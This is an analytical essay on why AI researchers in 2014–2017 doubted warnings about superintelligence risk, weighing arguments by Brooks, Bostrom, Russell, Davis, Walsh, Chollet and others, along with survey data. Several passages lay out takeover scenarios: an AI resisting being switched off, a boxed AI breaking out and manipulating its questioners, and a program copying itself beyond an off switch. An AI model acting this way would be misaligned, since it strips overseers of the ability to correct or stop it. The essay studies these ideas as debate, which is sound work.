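A person who could play Breakout would hardly notice a paddle a few pixels higher. The table doesn't show how far A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on the standard game. They were also promoting a rival system, and A3C's results varied enormously from one game to the next. Still, the low scores fit what Brooks and Bengio described. The last column counts against the view that machines are brittle by nature, since the Schema Network handled the same changes. However, it did so only in a simplified game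 and with the objects already identified for it.

### How far should brittleness have lowered the odds?

Brittleness is evidence that human-level AI is far away, because researchers would be more likely to see it in that case. The evidence is weaker if systems are also often brittle when human-level AI is fairly close.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two possibilities, human-level AI within 15 years or after more than 50, and someone begins by thinking them equally likely. They put the chance of seeing brittle systems today at 0.95 if human-level AI is more than 50 years away, and at 0.5 if it is less than 15 years away. Once they see that today's systems are brittle, the probability of the early date becomes

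(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 34%.

A fall from 50% to 34% is a good reason to expect the later date, but not to ignore the earlier one if the result could be catastrophic.

A skeptic who thinks systems should already be robust 15 years before they match people could replace the 0.5 with 0.1, which lowers the probability of the early date to about 10%. But the field's recent history was evidence against so low a number. Brooks wrote that image labeling in 2014 was much better than practitioners would have predicted five years earlier, and that many researchers had been sure there was no future in backpropagation, the training method behind it. In his 2017 essay he called the success of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, an isolated event that nobody had foreseen. He meant this as a warning against assuming that progress would continue at the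 same speed. But it counts equally against his own claim that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years, because people who had not foreseen one breakthrough could not rule out another in that time.

Daily experience can also make this kind of evidence feel stronger than it is. If a researcher saw three failures and treated them as independent, the same calculation would cut the probability of the early date to 13%, and ten failures would cut it to below 0.2%. But repeated failures are mostly evidence of the same fact, that current methods are brittle. Counting them separately may partly explain why experienced researchers were so confident, though nobody has measured this. In the skeptics' favor, people in the field also knew about unpublished failures, while someone who read only the papers would have overestimated how well the systems worked.

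### Would a capable machine be safe?

The advocates' central claim applied only to very capable machines. A network that labels static as a lion isn't very capable, so its mistakes can't show whether the claim is true.

If anything, the brittleness experiments were slightly worrying. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks with excellent test scores were not learning "the true underlying concepts" that determine the right answer. Training had rewarded correct labels on ordinary images but had not constrained what the network did with other images, much as Russell's optimizer is free to set any variable its objective omits. The resemblance is loose, because an image labeler doesn't pursue a goal. A machine that fails when someone moves the paddle would also be easy to defeat, so brittleness protects people while it lasts, but the researchers who complained about it were working hard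 to get rid of it.

Brooks did have arguments about highly capable machines, but they drew little on his experience with unreliable systems. He thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Bostrom could agree, since his orthogonality thesis allows that a machine might understand those problems and still pursue another goal. Brooks also expected plenty of warning, since people would meet "really grumpy machines" long before they met murderous ones, and would adjust. This is a better reply because it gives a reason to think that people could correct mistakes while they were still small, though it assumes that the earlier machines would show their faults openly.

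On one point, Brooks's experience supports the advocates. He thought it was futile to try to prove mathematically that an AI system's goals match people's, because large teams working for years could not prove that even a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. That is a good objection to one line of research, but it is also a reason to worry about much larger and more powerful software. Brooks answered that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them, but horses have never been more intelligent than people.

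Some people who knew the technology just as well were worried. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Russell's warning of "species-ending problems" and Legg's description of superintelligent AI as "the number one risk for this century." Legg's company had built AlphaGo and A3C, so he almost certainly knew their limits. Alexander's list in Slate Star Codex also included Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that A3C used. Sutton expected that advanced machines would not remain under human control.

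The 2016 survey shows that these three were unusual in their field, so experience may well have pushed most researchers toward doubt, but it did not make doubt inevitable. Russell could accept nearly everything Brooks said about existing machines, and he too expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. They disagreed about what followed from that, and years of building AI systems did not settle the question.

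### How the forecasts turned out

The skeptics were right about the short run. None of the 80 AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's survey in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026.

Brooks was also right that machines would be slow to master the physical world. In FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), he recalled first hearing a talk on autonomous vehicles in 1979. By 1990 a German team had a truck driving itself on the autobahn at 100 kilometers an hour. After the US military's robot-car contests of 2007, people expected self-driving cars to be everywhere immediately, but almost 20 years later the cars still worked only in small areas. Brooks blamed the "long tail" of rare situations that no one had prepared the cars for, which is another way of describing brittleness. LeCun had been more hopeful,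 writing that "your car will soon drive itself better than you can drive it."

Doubts about language, programming and mathematics aged much worse. In 2016 Bengio told Knight that he would say a machine understood language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. He thought that was still far off. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Both described the machines of the time accurately. Less than ten years later, chatbots could answer questions about whole books, and AI agents often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

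Selman had doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and told Popular Science that the barriers "may actually be fundamental." In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The barriers he had in mind were not fundamental, though he had hedged and called the matter "much less clear."

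In 2012, Bengio told people to ask again in ten years. By April 2024, his forecast was much shorter, and he thought superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, "or even the next few years," University Affairs reported.

Brooks hasn't lost the argument about competence, however. In January 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted his prediction that people were "not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs." Anyone who assumed that a program with a gold-medal score in mathematics could also drive a car anywhere would be making the mistake Brooks described. The same mistake can run in reverse, if someone sees a self-driving car struggle with rare situations and concludes that machines will stay bad at mathematics. The skeptics of 2014–2017 had good evidence that machines were unreliable, but unreliable machines still developed abilities that many of the skeptics thought were decades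 away.

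## Why did researchers distrust arguments from outside their field?

The skeptics also objected to who was giving the warnings and how they argued. In July 2017 Brooks told an audience at MIT that Hawking, Martin Rees (Britain's Astronomer Royal) and others who called AI an existential threat "don't work in AI themselves," AIwire reported. He meant Musk too, and robotics executives from Amazon and Toyota made a similar argument at the same event, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. The next month The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) quoted an essay by Ryan Calo, a law scholar at the University of Washington rather than an AI researcher. Calo wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had "no formal training in the field."

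Brooks was right that the people he named worked outside AI, but Russell, Legg and Sutton had given similar warnings and had worked in the field for years. His complaint is stronger when it concerns judgment, because someone who has never built an AI system can't easily tell which steps of an argument are weak. Brooks thought such people tended to mistake good performance at one task for general ability. Etzioni also distrusted Bostrom's data and attacked his surveys.

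Some of the distrust had little to do with the argument itself. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, observed that people outside mainstream AI had debated runaway machine intelligence more than people inside it. He thought this might be partly because many of the idea's proponents were outsiders. The idea had also become associated with life extension and with transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. Walsh was skeptical of runaway growth, but he called this association unfortunate because it distracted researchers from an important question.

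### Thought experiments in an experimental field

Bostrom's best-known examples describe machines that nobody had built. In one, people tell a machine to make paperclips, and it turns the whole galaxy into paperclips. Telling it to make exactly one million doesn't help, because it would then use up the resources of the universe checking that it had counted correctly, as *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) summarized the example.

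Machine-learning researchers usually settle disagreements by running competing systems on the same data and comparing their scores. A thought experiment has no score, and its author may never find out that a premise was wrong. A long argument can also fail at any step. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who complained that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies." If an argument has six steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the probability that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each step is 50% likely, the probability is less than 2%.

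This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure a catastrophe will happen, but a much weaker reason to ignore the subject, since a 26% chance of human extinction would be an emergency. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, and there could be others.

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about the dangers of future AI. The engineering approach starts from problems that existing systems already have, including minor ones that will probably get worse. The philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Both lead people to expect trouble from misaligned objectives. An engineer might cite Facebook's recommendation software and a philosopher might cite Bostrom, but only the philosopher is likely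 to conclude that the problem could threaten humanity's existence.

Steinhardt estimated that the median machine-learning researcher had "~0% sympathy" for the philosophy approach. This was only his impression, and he wrote it five years after the period. But he had entered the field in 2011, and his colleagues were probably not much more sympathetic in 2015.

He thought they were mistaken by their own standards. Machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained new kinds of behavior as researchers made them larger. An engineer who takes that record seriously should expect future systems to differ in kind from present ones, and so to fail in ways that no present system does. Some of those failures might appear too quickly for researchers to wait for them, and thought experiments are one of the few ways to look for them in advance.

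A critic commenting on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another essay in Steinhardt's series, said that all of Steinhardt's evidence for these sudden changes came from experiments, and asked whether the philosophers had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt answered that each approach had strengths and limits. He thought machine-learning researchers relied on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when making predictions, and he wanted something closer to an even split. He also thought philosophers underestimated how much well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal about later ones.

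The critic had a point, because thought experiments are bad at showing how likely something is or when it will happen. Researchers were right to be wary of Bostrom's arguments about the speed of an AI takeover. But thought experiments can show that a design has a flaw before anyone builds it. For example, a machine told only to "make a million paperclips" has no instruction to stop checking its count.

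### Insiders with the same worry

Several founders of computing and AI had raised the same concern decades earlier. Alan Turing, quoted on Slate Star Codex, expected machines to outstrip people soon after they began to think, and said that people would "at some stage" have to expect them "to take control." Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

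I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. This could set off an "intelligence explosion," in which each machine designs a more capable one. He wrote that the first machine of this kind would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* gives the full sentence. Walsh quoted the passage to argue against an explosion, and Alexander quoted it to show that experts took the idea seriously, but both ended the quotation just before the condition about control.

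These four pioneers show that outsiders weren't the only ones who worried. But none of them had an experiment to offer, so the complaint about thought experiments still applied. A skeptic could also reply that the pioneers were poor guides to the future of AI. Walsh mentions that many early researchers had made overly optimistic claims.

In 2009, a panel of AI researchers convened by the president of AAAI also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. According to Yampolskiy, the panel reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. But McAllester, who led the panel's discussion of long-term control, thought machines able to design better versions of themselves were inevitable and would be "incredibly dangerous."

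Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, questioned whether building AI made anyone an expert on its safety. He noted that most AI researchers specialize in one branch, such as computer vision, and that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. In his analogy, someone who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. He also rejected the complaint that many safety researchers don't write code, arguing that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

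He was right that these are different skills, but the comparison overstates the expertise of the safety researchers of 2014–2017. Experts on emergency exits can learn from real fires, and cybersecurity experts from real attacks. No superintelligence had ever escaped, so safety researchers' predictions about one had no track record. Neither group had proven expertise on the central question, though AI builders knew more about existing machines and people like Bostrom had spent longer on the argument.

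Alexander thought the demand for experts kept changing. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up, people replied that real experts didn't agree with them. He then published a list of AI researchers who did. One reader compared these researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about finding something are more likely to enter the field that looks for it.

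Alexander's remark about having nobody left to trust was a reply to this reader. It applies only to people who distrust both insiders and outsiders, and Brooks complained only about outsiders. The reader's theory is less damaging than it looks. If optimists about powerful AI are more likely to enter the field, people who think it would be disastrous may be more likely to stay out, and the remaining insiders will tend to be too relaxed.

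The reader who distrusted both groups argued that nobody had defined intelligence well enough to be an expert on it, but still trusted people who had built AI systems far more than MIRI. But if nobody is an expert on superintelligence, Brooks isn't either, so his confidence that it was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years deserves no special weight.

### Had the skeptics read the arguments?

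Advocates suspected that many skeptics were rejecting arguments they had never read. Brundage wrote that mischaracterizations of Bostrom's ideas "abound." Alexander noticed that an expert in the Marginal Revolution article had dismissed the danger because "smart computers won't create their own goals." That objection misses Bostrom's argument, as did Etzioni's comparison with a calculator.

LeCun, at least, understood the argument. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, he described the claim that a drive for control would appear as a subgoal of "whatever objective we give to our AIs," and then rejected it. He thought engineers would have to be extremely talented to build a robot that, in order to fetch coffee, stopped people from switching it off, and extremely careless not to give it any obvious safeguards. Advocates of the argument could answer that the hard part is knowing which safeguards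 are needed.

The best measurements of how much researchers knew come from after 2017. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited about 1,090 people to take a survey, most of whom had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), but only 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Seven of the eight appear below; nobody was unfamiliar with the eighth, "machine learning algorithms."

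| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue what people want | 33% |
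| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this was the share who knew it well or fairly well. That is still low for one of the two theses on which Bostrom's case rests. However, respondents could know the idea without knowing the term. In the survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term means. Machine-learning specialists also often don't know one another's vocabulary, as the figures for Markov random fields suggest.

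The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with safety terms. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

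The safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, probably account for part of that small correlation. Most of them had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. They had learned the vocabulary at work, and many had presumably chosen the work because they were worried.

Brooks could have found some support in the same survey. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others, and the safety researchers were weakest on difficult concepts such as Markov random fields. Each side tended to know less about what the other considered essential.

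A correlation also doesn't show which thing causes the other. Researchers may doubt the danger because they haven't read about it, or they may not have read about it because it sounds implausible. Nobody has time to read everything, so ignoring work that looks unpromising is usually sensible.

Field tried to test the first possibility by giving each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but opinions changed too little to distinguish the effect from chance. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, one would expect a good summary of the case to reduce it. The test was weak, though, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each one, and five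 minutes is little time to reconsider a view of the future.

Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, almost all of whom had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences, and explained the main arguments for AI risk to them. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the argument valid, including 30 who had never heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who answered a follow-up question said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but they did not say in which direction.

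The interviews partly support the charge of ignorance, since many researchers found the argument reasonable once somebody explained it. But another 40 never called it valid, even though they had just heard it. Their reasons may have been bad, but they were not simply ignorant of the argument. Some expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, and others thought testers would catch dangerous behavior before a system's release.

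By 2022, AI risk was far better known than in 2015, and language models had changed what researchers thought possible, so neither study shows what skeptics knew in the earlier years. The writings of informed critics are better evidence of that.

### Would a machine that understands morality follow it?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in October 2014, soon after it came out, and thanked MIRI's Muehlhauser for his feedback. He praised the first three chapters as the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but he thought the rest of the book had serious flaws. Davis is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's view that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

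Bostrom thought giving a machine human values would be extremely hard, yet he also expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator. Davis replied that a machine can't manipulate people well unless it understands what they consider right and wrong. If it understands human morality, he could not see why it would be technically difficult to make it follow that morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whose biographies the machine would have read, and telling it not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences.

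MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Davis's own example of manipulation supports this point, since a con artist understands the victim's sense of fairness and uses it against them.

The reply also points out a timing problem with the plan to use dead people. If engineers try it before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "preference" in code themselves and may get it wrong. If they wait until the machine can work out what the instruction means, they need some other way to make sure it will obey. Davis was probably right that learning what people consider moral would be one of the easier problems in AI, since today's chatbots can discuss ethical questions fluently. But his argument also needed a way to make the machine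 act on what it learned.

Davis also wanted every robot to have an off switch that it could neither reach nor block, perhaps one that set off a small grenade inside the robot. Such a switch would be a good precaution for a machine in one place, but much less help against a program that had copied itself to other computers. Yampolskiy pointed to computer viruses to show why "just turn it off" may not be practical.

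MIRI complained that Davis had exaggerated some of Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or that building it would be easy. It still counted his review among the more substantive criticisms it had received. Davis wrote that general AI was "potentially dangerous" and that he had no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence, although he did not expect such rules to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future. Such rules were more drastic than anything in the open letter that advocates signed three months later. But he rejected Bostrom's assumption that nearly all-powerful machines were coming and that people could only try to make them moral.

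### Would machine intelligence run away?

Davis and Walsh both doubted that faster computers would be much more intelligent. Davis pointed out that a computer can do anything a machine ten times as fast can do, if it is given ten times as long. Walsh, adapting an image from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, argued that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

MIRI's response to Davis argued that saving time is what makes speed dangerous. Bostrom had estimated that hardware at least a million times as fast as the brain is physically possible. At a million times the speed, a machine as able as a human scientist could do about 114 years of thinking in an hour. Some research would still be slow, because a machine that needs a particle accelerator has to wait for someone to build it. This is a good answer to Davis, but not to Walsh, whose example was a dog that can't play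 chess however fast it thinks. But speed matters once a machine is about as capable as a person, and Walsh himself predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

His paper therefore left open the possibility of superintelligence, while giving six arguments that machines would not improve themselves at an exponential rate. One of the strongest, in his view, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech and images, but people had designed every improvement to deep learning itself, with a lot of effort. People are also much better at learning a particular skill than at learning how to learn.

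This was true of the systems of 2016, but it is less convincing for the machines Walsh expected later. If people can improve learning methods with human intelligence, a machine with superhuman intelligence should be able to improve them too. It would need only the talents of a good AI researcher, not a special talent for self-improvement. This also weakens Walsh's objection that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence. That level matters here because humans now do the research.

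Walsh also argued that improvements might shrink. Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 1, its first improvement adds *a*, and each later improvement is *r* times the one before, with *r* less than 1. However many times it improves, its intelligence never exceeds

1 + *a* / (1 − *r*).

If *a* and *r* are both one half, the limit is 2, which is Walsh's example of a machine that improves itself forever but never more than doubles its intelligence. If *a* stays the same but *r* is 0.9, the limit is 6, and if *r* is 1 or more, there is no limit. Walsh thought AI's history of easy early gains followed by slow progress pointed to a low *r*. That was a reasonable guess, but nobody had measured *r* for machines that design other machines, because no such machines existed.

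Some advocates already knew these objections. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) noted that he had published similar arguments a year before Walsh, along with evidence on the other side, and had concluded that runaway growth was somewhat more likely than not. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also discussed Walsh's arguments and suggested that machines might surpass people through better ways of representing knowledge, not only through greater speed. The two sides gave different weight to much the same considerations. Even if Walsh's conclusion is correct, it removes only part of the danger. Slow growth would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but a misaligned machine that took decades to surpass people could still end up beyond their control.

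François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the popular machine-learning software Keras, raised a more fundamental objection in a November 2017 essay he first called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion." According to his own summary, reprinted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence is stored in civilization, not in individual brains. He argued that people's surroundings, not their brains, now limit what they can do, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

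Chollet partly relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this, because the theorem is about random problems. If someone randomly chooses one of 1,000 combinations for a lock, nobody can do better than trying them one by one, which takes about 500 attempts on average. But someone looking for a word in an alphabetical list of 1,000 can keep halving the list and find it in about ten steps. Real-world problems usually have some structure like this, which an intelligent machine could exploit.

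The claim about culture is harder to answer. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's complaint that believers treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky thought "superpower" described well how a human would look to a chimpanzee, and added that the civilization of 2017 would look magical to people in 1517. But the second example helps Chollet's case. People in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools.

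The chimpanzee is a better example for Yudkowsky, because a chimpanzee raised in a modern city still can't learn physics. Culture made people powerful, but only a certain kind of brain could take part in it. Chollet gave a good reason to doubt that a machine alone in a laboratory would become enormously powerful just by thinking. But the machines that worried Bostrom could read what people had written, use the tools people had built and persuade people to help them.

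## Were researchers defending their field as a group?

Some arguments Russell heard from other AI researchers were so weak that he looked for a psychological explanation. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so nobody needs to worry about superhuman AI. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) listed five such remarks by well-known researchers he chose not to name. He thought that a threat to someone's life's work could lead an intelligent person to say things they would later want to take back. He also suspected tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" when people seem to be attacking AI.

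Tribalism is different from self-interest. A researcher with a secure job and no company shares could still resent outsiders who call the field dangerous, and could accept a poor argument because colleagues make it.

### Denial, deflection and quick solutions

In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Russell described how technical audiences react when they first hear about AI risk. Some deny that the problem is real. Others admit it is real but deflect it, saying that nobody can solve it, that other things matter more, or that it is better not to mention it. Still others immediately propose a simple solution.

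Russell had good replies to several of these reactions. He reminded people who thought superintelligence impossible that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When people said that nobody can control research, Russell pointed to the biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s until they had safety rules.

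One popular quick solution was to keep a superintelligent machine in a box and only let it answer questions. Russell replied that a machine built to give accurate answers in a reasonable time would have an incentive to break out and acquire more computing power, and to control the people asking so that they asked only easy questions.

Russell's labels describe what people said, but they don't explain why they said it. "Denial" also assumes that the problem is real, which was the point in dispute. Russell's discussion of denial included the reply that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, so a researcher who had weighed the evidence carefully and expected to wait centuries would still count as a denier. He allowed that some denials were "more substantial" than wishful thinking. Proposing a quick solution is especially poor evidence of tribalism, because someone who suggests an off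 switch has already accepted that the machine might need one. Russell wrote that he too had started looking for an easy solution once he understood the problem.

### "Or probably even possible"

Russell's main evidence for tribalism is a single sentence from *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (September 2016). This was the first report of AI100, a Stanford project that plans to assess AI and its effects on society for a hundred years. The report's 17-person panel, which included Brooks and Etzioni, wrote that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

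To Russell's knowledge, the panel's members were the first serious AI researchers to say publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. In an extract from his book in IEEE Spectrum, he compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the panel had offered no arguments or evidence, and wrote, "I suspect that the main reason is tribalism."

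In the book itself, Russell also suspected a second reason, that researchers find the prospect of superintelligent machines very uncomfortable. He called this the gorilla problem, because gorillas now survive only if people let them. If such machines are impossible, researchers don't have to think about ending up like gorillas. That would be wishful thinking, which a researcher could fall into alone, but readers of the magazine saw only the accusation against the group.

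In context, the sentence looks less like a change of mind. The panel began the paragraph by calling the frightening AI of films and novels fictional, and ended it by saying that Hollywood uses AI to make such films. The panel was writing about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat." GeekWire told its readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years, and most people probably understood the report that way.

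The panel's view of intelligence also allows for superhuman machines. They wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind, and that the brain therefore has no special status. They described the field as a continual effort to push forward the frontier of machine intelligence. None of this suggests that they had given up the field's old aim. Russell also overstated their claim, since they wrote "probably" and did not mention human-level AI.

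But he had a point, because if the panel only wanted to correct the movies, it could have stopped at "on the horizon." It added "or probably even possible," a claim about what anyone could ever build, and did not defend it. Careless drafting is one explanation. The wording also may not have reflected every member's opinion, since the panel's acknowledgments thank Barbara Grosz, who chaired AI100's standing committee, for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees."

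A simpler explanation is that some of the panel believed it. Six months earlier, a quarter of the AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's anonymous survey had said that superintelligence would never arrive. In 2015, Selman had publicly suggested that there might be fundamental barriers to machines becoming great programmers or mathematicians. Russell was right that this opinion was poorly supported, but it was not a sudden reversal that needed a special motive.

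Russell's explanation is only a guess, which he introduced with "I suspect." He did not quote a panel member or show that any of them had earlier said the opposite. He also noticed that it is odd to defend AI by saying it will never succeed. A group protecting AI's reputation would do better to say that AI will be powerful and good for people. The panel did say a lot of this, but they also warned that predictive policing could lead to unjustified monitoring of innocent people, that AI could displace workers, and that biased data could lead to racial discrimination. They would probably not have given these warnings if they treated all criticism of AI as an attack.

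Russell used another passage from the report as an example of researchers calling for silence. In it, the panel warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion," it would make missteps that impeded work on safety. But the panel also called for a "vigorous and informed debate" about how to steer AI. Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the panel and the standing committee had meant the report to start conversations. Still, the debate they had in mind was about matters such as privacy and who would share in the benefits, and the report gave readers little encouragement to raise worries about losing control of machines.

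### A habit of not asking

Researchers could also have dismissed the warnings as a group without anyone feeling attacked. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment for New Scientist, Krueger wrote that before 2012 he knew the arguments about AI risk but assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical." In his account, several rounds of hype had ended in disappointment, so researchers had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as autonomous driving. Most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders asked, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

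A habit like this can spread without anyone intending to protect the field. Suppose a student in 2005 asks a supervisor what will happen when machines are as intelligent as people. The supervisor smiles and suggests a project on recognizing road signs. The student notices that nobody publishes papers on the question and that the people who talk about it are mostly not scientists. Ten years later, the student is a professor who sincerely finds the question silly but has never looked closely at the arguments.

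Other insiders described something similar. McAllester, in a blog post that Slate Star Codex quotes, wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence." The AI100 panel wrote that people in the field had no precise definition of AI and were guided by a rough sense of direction and an imperative to "get on with it." Russell recalled that when he began work on his textbook, researchers had given little or no thought to what would happen if they reached their goal. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" but reached no firm conclusion. Russell became convinced only by 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream.

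Researchers who were defending AI's reputation should have objected to frightening predictions but not to flattering ones, while researchers who had learned to distrust all talk of human-level AI should have objected to both. McAllester's colleagues apparently objected to both, and so did some of the best-known skeptics. Brooks thought that enthusiasts overestimated AI for the same reason that worried people did. Walsh argued against an intelligence explosion even though many who believed in one looked forward to it. This favors Krueger's explanation over Russell's, at least for these researchers.

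Krueger's account also fits the survey by Müller and Bostrom. Attendees of the general-intelligence conference, who still wanted to build machines with broad human abilities, thought an extremely bad outcome much more likely on average than the most-cited researchers did. Perhaps people who still held the field's original aim had also kept asking what would happen if they achieved it. But people who already expected very powerful machines may have been more likely to attend such a conference.

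The habit may have been rational. In the decades before 2012, a researcher who ignored every prediction that human-level AI was about to arrive would have been right every time and saved a lot of effort. That record was a good reason to doubt predictions that it would come soon, but it had no bearing on whether superintelligence would be safe. A researcher who had picked up the habit from colleagues might also not notice if the reason for it went away. Krueger's account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. He relied on his own experience and was himself worried about AI risk.

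Some researchers also seem to have felt that it would be embarrassing to disagree. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that, "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles," he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. He still published this under his own name, but others may have been more cautious.

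### What they said in private

If many researchers were cautious in this way, Russell's report that senior people were privately taking the issue seriously would make sense. Each of them would have seen only unconcerned colleagues, which would have been another reason to keep quiet. The field could then have looked much more confident than its members were.

Anonymous surveys are a better guide to how common this was, because respondents have little to lose by being candid. The 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues found more concern than newspaper readers would have expected, but few respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. Anonymity did not make everyone more sympathetic to the warnings. The Fellow who compared Bostrom to Trump in Etzioni's survey was ruder than the well-known skeptics were under their own names.

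Russell was still reporting others' private worries in 2026, when he told NDTV that nearly all the leading AI chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity and would say privately, "I wish I could stop." He named Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the only one who had said so publicly. Even if this is accurate, it is about company leaders twelve years later and does not show what LeCun or Brooks thought in 2014.

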